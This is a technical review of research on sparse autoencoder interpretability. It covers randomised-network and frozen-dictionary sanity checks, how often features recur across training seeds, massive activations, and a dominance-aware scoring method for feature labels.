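Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each dictionary and graded the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. Heap and colleagues summarised the grades as the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5. The noise control scored about 0.5, with scores from 0.46 to 0.57 for five features that they print in full, so the grader was not simply approving every label. The three randomised versions scored far closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The paper shows this as curves for each layer and doesn't give a single average.

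Explained variance followed a broadly similar pattern. The result also held for two of the models with ten times as much training text, and for another with several dictionary widths.

For the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained a very small dictionary with only four features active per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its interpretability scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the score depends little on the dictionary. The score is still sensitive to some faults, since a dictionary trained on only 1 million tokens scored much worse in the later layers.

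### Features for "trainers" and "Stark"

One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from a re-randomised version, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Heap and colleagues print nine sample features from the randomised versions, and each fires on a single token in the passages shown.

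A feature like this is easy to label and easy to grade. Heap and colleagues suspected that average scores were hiding the difference between such features and more abstract ones, so they measured how widely each feature spreads its activation over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation over its top examples that falls on token $t$. The entropy $H$ is zero if the feature fires only on "trainers" and grows as the firing spreads over more tokens.

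This measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy everywhere, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. But in the largest model, only the trained version had features with both high entropy and a high score. One of these, at layer 20, has an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900. All five of its printed examples name actresses, such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham, although its label mentions only parts of surnames.

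The researchers also print 16 randomly chosen features from the trained version of this model, two from each of eight layers. The average entropy rises from 0.14 in the first four of these layers to 0.52 in the last four, while the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The sample is small, but it suggests that choosing a layer by its average score would favour the layers with the simplest features.

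An invented example shows how two very different dictionaries can get the same average:

| | Single-token features | Other features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 50%, scoring 0.95 | 50%, abstract, scoring 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Random network | 80%, scoring 0.95 | 20%, unreadable, scoring 0.50 | 0.86 |

Several researchers made this objection soon after the study appeared. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes the similar scores to single-token features. Another blames the evaluation method and would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse. The thread also cites a similar result that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 with their shuffled model. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

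The entropy results support these commenters' view of the features, but the average score still can't distinguish the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues seem to have moved towards the same position. Their first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that dictionaries offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised version, whose title is about the metrics, states that the result does not imply that dictionaries fail to find meaningful features in real models.

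The "trainers" feature is still coherent, and someone who wanted to find that word in a text could use it.

### How the text gets through

A dictionary can capture structure in a random network because the network's weights, though random, are fixed. The same token always enters as the same vector, and the network always transforms it in the same way, so the token leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. The noise control removes this consistency.

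Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the text is already a sum of a few directions and the network preserves that structure. Suppose an input is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$ plus a little noise, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the directions of the concepts and $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

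The concepts now have new directions, the columns of $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$, but $\mathbf{z}$ hasn't changed. A dictionary can learn the new directions just as well as the old ones. The equation covers only a single multiplication by $\mathbf{W}$, but the researchers found that the output of a small random network that also zeroes negative values still looked like a sum of a few directions.

The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. The researchers passed two kinds of artificial data, sums of a few planted directions and Gaussian noise, through a random two-layer network. Before the network, dictionaries could describe the planted data with far fewer active features than the noise. Afterwards the gap was much smaller, so even the noise looked fairly sparse. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random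 network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in their language models.

### Three handicapped dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and handicapped the dictionary. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder starts with random feature directions and never changes them. Only the encoder learns.
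- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder scores each feature with random weights that never change, so chance largely decides which text activates it. The thresholds and the directions still learn.

If the usual scores certify that a dictionary has learned meaningful features, a normal dictionary should easily beat all three.

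The main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. It uses the BatchTopK design, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens rather than a fixed number for each token.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
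| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing picks the one or five features whose activations best separate examples of a concept from other text, then measures the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses them, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps some feature activations between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. After a good edit, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan but still outputs that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

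The headline results compare the best baseline on each test with fully trained dictionaries. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionaries, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. On automated interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 against 0.90. For this last test, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features per dictionary and predicted which of 100 passages would activate each one. Half of those passages were random text, which is easy to reject.

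Probing and editing both search the dictionary before they measure anything. Probing picks the best of 73,728 features, and editing trains a mask that selects which features to swap. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary this large, some features will match a concept by chance.

They also read some of the best-scoring of the 200 features themselves. In the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, they found features with labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and others about future deadlines or kindness. So a heavily constrained dictionary can contain features that look abstract and coherent. This doesn't show how many it contains, because they looked at the top of the ranking in what they called a brief analysis.

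A second inspection compared trained dictionaries with completely random ones on CLIP, an image model. The researchers looked at images from four points in each feature's activation range, not only those with the strongest activations. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

### How random are the baselines?

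Saying that frozen dictionaries match normal ones overstates some of these results. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between the two, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The normal dictionary was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal, because each dictionary had only three training runs. In one case, the best baseline scored 0.736 on probing and the normal dictionary scored 0.813.

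The editing scores at Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama provide very little evidence either way. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get no credit for the target and nearly full credit for leaving everything else alone. Normal dictionaries score between 0.51 and 0.53 in these cases, and one failed baseline, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, still scores 0.485.

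A more basic problem is that the frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and interpretability and probing scores depend on that, so these baselines' good scores on the two tests are not very surprising. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for interpretability, and it does much worse. Only about 30% of its features score above 0.7, while the normal dictionary averages 0.90.

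Even those 30% depend partly on the trained model, whose activations already place similar texts close together. With 160 of 73,728 features active at a time, an average feature fires on about 0.2% of tokens, so under the frozen encoder it responds only to the tokens whose activations lie furthest along a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT that the texts furthest along a random direction often share a theme.

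The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$, and they conclude that this baseline is very unlikely to align with the model's real features. But a direction doesn't have to start near the feature to move towards it. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the random start and $\mathbf{f}$ a true feature, which in 2,304 dimensions will be almost perpendicular to it. The limit allows the direction

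$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 would still allow about 0.31.

This freedom seems to matter. When the frozen decoder starts from the same kind of random directions but can't move them, its explained variance is 0.430 instead of 0.785, and its editing score is 0.562 instead of 0.728. Probing barely changes, at 0.669 and 0.659, as expected if it depends on the encoder. The frozen decoder in the table above had an advantage, because the researchers drew its directions to follow the overall spread of real activations.

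The criticism of the scores is still serious. A dictionary with completely fixed directions scored within 0.03 of the normal one on single-feature probing. A good probing score therefore can't show that the model uses a feature's direction, which matters because people rely on those directions to steer models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately. Each baseline takes about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor at the size they used for Gemma and Llama.

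### Looking for 3,200 known features

The true directions of features in a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Every dictionary had the correct width, 3,200, and the correct number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any learned direction was above 0.8.

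In the simpler setting, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

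In the more realistic setting, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The feature frequencies help explain how reconstruction can score well when so many features are missing. They are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the top fraction $q$ of features by frequency accounts for roughly $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all firings. The top 8% produce about 55% of the firings, and the top 43% produce almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss more than half of the features with very little loss in reconstruction, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare features.

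It is less certain how far this result applies to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic setting can only be harder than the simple one in which dictionaries failed. But their setting is unusually crowded, with 32 features per dimension and 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions. In one of their own experiments, Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and ordinary ReLU dictionaries recovered them almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because real dictionaries are at least that wide, but researchers choose a dictionary's width, and nobody knows how many features a real model has.

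TopK kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, but not on real activations from Gemma. On Gemma, the gap between the frozen and normal dictionaries was about the same for TopK as for the other designs.

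## The same data, a different seed, different features

If a dictionary's features are properties of the language model, training a second dictionary on the same activations with a different random seed should produce mostly the same features. A feature that appears in only one run may depend more on the seed than on the model. This matters most for claims about single features and for plans to certify a model by listing all its features, since those plans assume there is only one such list.

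### Matching two dictionaries

Reordering a dictionary's features does not change its output, so feature 12 in one run has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare features by direction, not by number. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other run and maximizes the total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

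Suppose two runs, A and B, have three features each, with these decoder similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.15. Pairing A3 with B1 instead would lower the total to 2.00. A3's similarity to B3 is only 0.40, too low to count, so two of the three features are shared. If the encoder matching gives the same pairs but A2's encoder similarity is 0.60, only A1 counts as shared. A looser rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour is already matched to another feature. It would match A3 with B1 and count all three features as shared.

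In real dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give almost the same results. The choice of similarity threshold matters more. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

### Nine runs on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries on the output of one layer of neurons in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different random seeds. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, and only 42% of them were shared. The 30% figure that Delisle and Tan cite for Llama 3 8B comes from the same study, which used dictionaries with 131,000 features for that model.

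They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other runs, only about 1% would have gone unmatched ($0.58^8$). So some features recur in nearly every run, while others rarely recur at all.

The fraction of features shared across seeds fell as dictionaries got wider and as more features could fire at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths than for TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

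Some apparent agreement may also come from a shared seed. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they used the same seed for every dictionary, so a match between two of those dictionaries is weaker evidence than a match between independent runs.

Unshared features were less interpretable on average, though many were still easy to read. Detection scores averaged 0.72 over the whole dictionary and tended to be higher for features found in more runs. One unshared feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. It was matched to a feature in the other run with a similarity of about 0.10, whose label described characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, but their score distributions show that a substantial fraction of the features found in only one run had good labels, so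 anyone who trains a single dictionary will miss some readable features.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With more runs, researchers can estimate how often each feature recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared other designs at the same width:

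| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most repeatable design reconstructs the activations least accurately, so a high recurrence rate alone does not make a dictionary better. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

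The unstable features fired less often and had less effect on the model. To allow for their lower frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Labels of unstable features also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels of stable features.

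Recurrence also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although some of the features still got high detection scores.

### Similar scores from less data

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it performs tasks such as reconstructing activations or detecting concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionaries with similar scores also have similar features. They trained dictionaries of four designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million.

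The table shows BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The three right-hand columns give the reference's score minus the smaller run's, averaged over several settings, so a negative number means the smaller run did better.

| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference | Model performance preserved | Automated interpretability | Probing with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 0.007 | 0.032 | −0.022 |
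| 25 million | 16.9% | 0.002 | 0.008 | −0.036 |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.006 |

At 50 million tokens, the scores were almost as good as the reference's, but 71% of the features still had no close match. ReLU dictionaries had more features in common, with the shared portion rising from 28% to 47%. Some scores got worse with more data. For example, the ReLU reference did about 0.10 worse on absorption than the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens.

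Ghosh and colleagues also explain mathematically why good scores don't guarantee the same features. They prove that training on a random fraction of the data leads to the same features in the limit, but only if both runs have the same objective, enough data and successful optimisation. There must also be only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. If two different dictionaries reach the same lowest loss, more data can't determine which one a run learns.

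This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. Without a second reference run on 500 million tokens, it is hard to tell how much of the missing 71% is due to less data and how much would differ between any two runs. The runs may have started from the same random numbers, since two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same feature number in both dictionaries. One of those two pairs has a similarity below 0.2 and rather different labels, the word "average" and mathematical formatting. A shared start could make the dictionaries look more alike than dictionaries from independent runs would.

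This also affects a weaker measure in the paper, the share of features for which the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner. That share was 67% at 5 million tokens, but some of these features may have little in common with their partners except their starting point.

### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan often found that the features that matter most to a model were less repeatable than others, contrary to what one would expect. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when each feature's strength was set to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

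They traced this to massive activations, the few extreme values that put most of the variance along a single direction. A TopK dictionary can reproduce that direction in many equally accurate ways. Suppose the activation is 10 units along a direction $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. One run might learn these two features:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = 0.5\,\mathbf{v} + 0.866\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.5\,\mathbf{v} - 0.866\,\mathbf{u}$$

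If each feature fires at strength 10, the parts along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel and the sum is exactly $10\,\mathbf{v}$. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}'$ and do just as well. Any feature from one run then has a similarity of only 0.25 to any feature from the other, so none match.

Setting $\mathbf{d}_1$ to zero leaves $5\,\mathbf{v} - 8.66\,\mathbf{u}$, so the reconstruction has lost half of the real signal and gained a large component that was never in the activation. The squared error is 100, of which 75 comes from the component along $\mathbf{u}$. The feature looks essential because removing it breaks the cancellation.

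The real dictionaries contained 38 to 106 features of this kind, about 1% of those that ever fired. At most 2.6% of these features recurred. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that were perpendicular to the dominant direction, which left the reconstruction of that direction intact. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the features entirely.

A remedy called bypass subtracts the dominant component from the activation before passing the rest to the dictionary, then adds that component back afterwards. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 features shared across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding from the ranking any features that point even slightly along the dominant direction worked about as well.

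A small penalty on the sum of the strengths also helped. The two features in the example have a total strength of 20, while a single feature along $\mathbf{v}$ would need only 10, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised top-50 sharing from 6% to 95% and left reconstruction almost unchanged.

The effect depends on the model and on how researchers measure importance. The two Gemma 2 models, where one direction is less dominant, already shared 87% and 92% of their top 50 features. In GPT-2, ranking features by replacing each one's strength with another of its own non-zero values, instead of zero, gave 83% sharing even without bypass.

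Bypass also didn't remove most of the seed dependence. Across the whole GPT-2 dictionary, seeds shared 47% of features before bypass and 44% after. Massive activations can explain why irreproducible features rank at the top in importance, but not why about half of the dictionary doesn't recur across seeds.

### Artefacts, or parts of a larger set?

On one reading, unstable features are artefacts of training that researchers should ignore. The cancelling features described above fit this reading well, and the small effect of removing unstable features supports it. Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also supports it. They pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. This dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, while a dictionary built from the least repeatable features did much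 worse.

On the other reading, several dictionaries can be equally valid descriptions of the same activations, each containing part of a larger set of possible features. The feature for Supreme Court citations is hard to dismiss as an artefact because it fires on a clear and specific pattern.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue against the idea that there is one correct list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of features that don't break down into simpler ones. They tested completeness by adding features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Features that resembled an existing one tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then included the same information twice. Features without a close match, such as one that responds to "make sure", tended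 to improve it.

To see whether features break down further, researchers trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of another. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini used the parts to pick the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of the original features.

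This evidence concerns width more than seeds. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. A ReLU dictionary can therefore be highly repeatable at one width but change at another, so even a feature that recurs in every run may not be a basic unit of the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs may find the same region of the activation space but divide it along different axes, an explanation that falls between the two readings. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries recovered the plane itself.

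In GPT-2 the region is much wider. By the researchers' measure, unstable features span about 60% of the available dimensions, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. But chance overlap wouldn't explain why a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in another. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

One test that could help separate the readings is to add an unmatched feature from one run to a dictionary from another run of the same width. If the feature holds information that the second dictionary lacks, reconstruction on new text should improve. A cancelling feature should make reconstruction worse, because its partners are missing.

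Training more runs would also help show whether each run samples from a fixed list of features. If that list is of moderate length, nearly every feature should eventually match one from another run. The results so far suggest it is not, since the share of unmatched features in Pythia fell only slowly over nine runs, and about a tenth of GPT-2's features recurred in fewer than five of 95 other runs. The list could still be very long, or there could be no list, if a region can be divided along any axes.

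Researchers could test that last possibility by changing the model's activation along one run's features, along another run's features for the same region, and along random directions within it. If all three had equally specific effects on the output, the choice of axes would be arbitrary. If one run's features had more specific effects, they would be more likely to be units that the model uses, even if few other runs found them.

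## Are the most active features the least coherent?

Delisle and Tan showed that in models with massive activations, the features that matter most to predictions are often the hardest to find again in a second run. In October 2026, Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang tested whether the features that fire most strongly are also harder to interpret than the rest. Their study, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, covers more than 600 dictionaries and 28,000 sampled features, mostly from language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

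### A feature's share of the activation

Dominance is a feature's share of the total activation on one token $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Suppose four features fire on "Oban" in the sentence "The ferry to Oban leaves at nine".

| Feature | Strength | Dominance | Score of its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a name | 12 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Places in Scotland | 4 | 20% | 0.9 |
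| Timetables | 3 | 15% | 0.8 |
| Boats | 1 | 5% | 0.9 |

The unweighted average of the four scores is 0.75. The average weighted by dominance is only 0.585, because the feature with the worst label supplies most of the activation. Someone who looks at the strongest features first, as researchers often do, will get an impression closer to the weighted figure. For example, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models trained to have particular quirks, ranked features by activation, kept the top 150, and reported the share of total activation that came from relevant features.

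Zhang and Wang rank all the features in a dictionary by mean dominance, which they calculate by averaging each feature's dominance over all tokens, counting zero where the feature does not fire. If the name feature fires on one token in 10 and the Scottish feature on one in 1,000, always with the shares above, their mean dominances are 6% and 0.02%.

Activation is very concentrated in real dictionaries. In the median dictionary, 3.3% of the features supply half of the total activation. A random sample of 100 features would contain about three of these, so its average score would be a poor guide to their scores. This is Zhang and Wang's strongest argument against sampling features uniformly. But such a sample would include about 25 features from the most dominant quarter, not only one or two, as they claim it might.

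### Five criteria for a dictionary

Dominance is part of a broader proposal about what a dictionary should look like. Ideally, every feature would match one concept, every concept would match one feature, and a person could read the few features that fire on any input. Zhang and Wang turn this into five criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has two features | Similarity of feature directions |
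| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | No feature mixes concepts | How well a label predicts firing |
| No dead units | Every feature gets used | Firing frequency |
| Per-input sparsity | Few features fire at once | L0 |

A dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts has to omit or merge some concepts, and one with too many features ends up with dead or duplicate ones. This assumes there is a right number of concepts, but Leask and colleagues' results on dictionaries of different widths cast doubt on that. Zhang and Wang accept that the list of concepts depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses.

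### Putting three passages in order

Zhang and Wang call their test of monosemanticity DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. It has three steps:

1. Zhang and Wang discard features that fire in fewer than 80 of the collected passages, which are 16 tokens long. They sort the others by mean dominance, divide them into quarters, and sample 20 features from each quarter.
2. The language model Mistral-7B reads a feature's 20 strongest passages, without seeing the activation strengths, and writes a label. The prompt asks for at most 15 words, to discourage labels that list several unrelated meanings.
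3. The same model acts as a judge. Given only the label and three new passages, with high, medium and low activation, it puts the passages in order. A feature's score is the share of 20 such questions on which the whole order is right.

Three passages can be ordered in six ways, so guessing gives a score of about 17%. If a label only helps the judge pick out the strongest passage, the judge has to guess the order of the other two, and the score is 50%.

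Detection and fuzzing scores, by contrast, come from yes-or-no questions about whether a feature fires. Zhang and Wang object that such questions can fail to expose a bad label when the text is chosen at random. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time, and the incomplete label "Socrates" would look perfect. This is less of a problem for EleutherAI's detection test, which deliberately includes passages where the feature fires.

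They object to the fixed activation bins in OpenAI's simulation method, which divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum into equal steps. If one outlier passage reaches a strength of 100 and all the others lie between 1 and 9, the others all fall into the lowest of ten bins, so the test can't distinguish a 1 from a 9. DAME avoids this by ranking each feature's own passages.

To compare the methods, Zhang and Wang invented 80 features whose strength followed known rules. They gave each feature a correct label and a second label with the high and medium cases swapped. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. Scoring with fixed bins did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods for at most 22. The yes-or-no methods were bound to do poorly, because the two labels differ only in how strongly the feature fires. The test shows that DAME is sensitive to the order of strengths,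 but a feature can be coherent even if nobody can predict that order.

Some published labels illustrate the difference. One describes XML tags and attributes such as "minOccurs", which sounds fairly specific, but it scored 0. A much vaguer label, "conjunctions, prepositions, and modal verbs", scored 0.9. The XML feature may well be coherent but activate with a strength that depends on something its label leaves out.

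The scores may also be inflated. In the published procedure the correct order is always A, B, C, and Zhang and Wang mention shuffling the passages only in the test with invented features. Without shuffling, a judge that tends to answer A, B, C would do well with any label, though this wouldn't obviously create a difference between dominant features and others.

### A small average gap

The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. Across this many dictionaries, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$), but it is small, at less than half a question out of 20 per feature. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of dictionaries. A feature's dominance is therefore a weak predictor of how good its label will be.

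The gap depends on the dictionary's design. In the table below, P-anneal is a variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training, and Gated dictionaries compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

| Design | Score of the dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
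| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| Plain ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

Neither Gated nor JumpReLU dictionaries had a significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suggest that these dictionaries have so many active features that no single one gets a large share. On artificial data, where they controlled the sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries had a significant deficit, as this explanation predicts. Only 3 of 15 Gated dictionaries did, so the explanation fits them less well.

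The result also depends on the language model. Dominant features did 6.3 points worse in one collection of dictionaries for Pythia, but 2.7 points better in a collection for GPT-2 small. For the larger Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, dominant features did worse in 42%, 50% and 42% of dictionaries, which is no more than one would expect if dominance made no difference. For Gemma 2 9B, they did worse in 75% of dictionaries.

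### Does the gap survive other checks?

The length limit on labels does not seem to cause the gap. Zhang and Wang tried label limits of 15, 30 and 60 words on 28 dictionaries, and the dominant quarter stayed between 4 and 5 points behind.

Firing frequency is a more serious alternative explanation, because dominant features tend to fire more often, which may make their questions harder. According to the paper, the high passages rank 21st to 40th by strength and the medium passages rank 41st to 60th. If a feature fires in 1,500 passages, both groups come from the top 4% and may be almost equally strong, whereas if it fires in only 80, they cover much more of its range. But when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fire about equally often, the gap was still 2.0 to 2.5 points.

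They also repeated the test on six dictionaries with GPT-5.6 Sol as the labeller, the judge or both. Including the original set-up, dominant features did worse in 23 of the 24 combinations of dictionary and models. The average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points depending on the models used. The six dictionaries were not typical, since their gap in the original set-up was 11.3 points, about five times the overall average.

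On two dictionaries with gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found no deficit. Zhang and Wang conclude that yes-or-no tests miss the problem. Labels for dominant features may also predict where those features fire as well as other labels do, and be worse only at predicting how strongly. A feature that fires on nearly every comma might behave like this without mixing concepts.

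Artificial data with 128 known concepts makes it possible to score features without a judge. In 71 of 105 dictionaries, dominant features were significantly less clearly tied to one concept than the rest. A related measure is how reliably a single concept is present when a feature fires, corrected for how common the concept is. A perfect feature would score 1. Dominant features averaged 0.08 to 0.09 and the others 0.10 to 0.11, so the dominant ones were slightly worse, though almost no features in these dictionaries matched a single concept cleanly.

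Other studies have looked at features that fire very often, which overlap with dominant ones. Gao and colleagues had the impression that GPT-2 dictionaries with many such features were noticeably less interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, reports that almost none of its high-frequency features were crisply interpretable. By contrast, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens can reflect real computation. Its examples include features that track a token's position in the text, which a labeller shown only highlighted words could easily miss.

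### Two features that write the same thing

Zhang and Wang also found more duplication among dominant features. They count two features as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, and they had more than the average in 71.5% of dictionaries.

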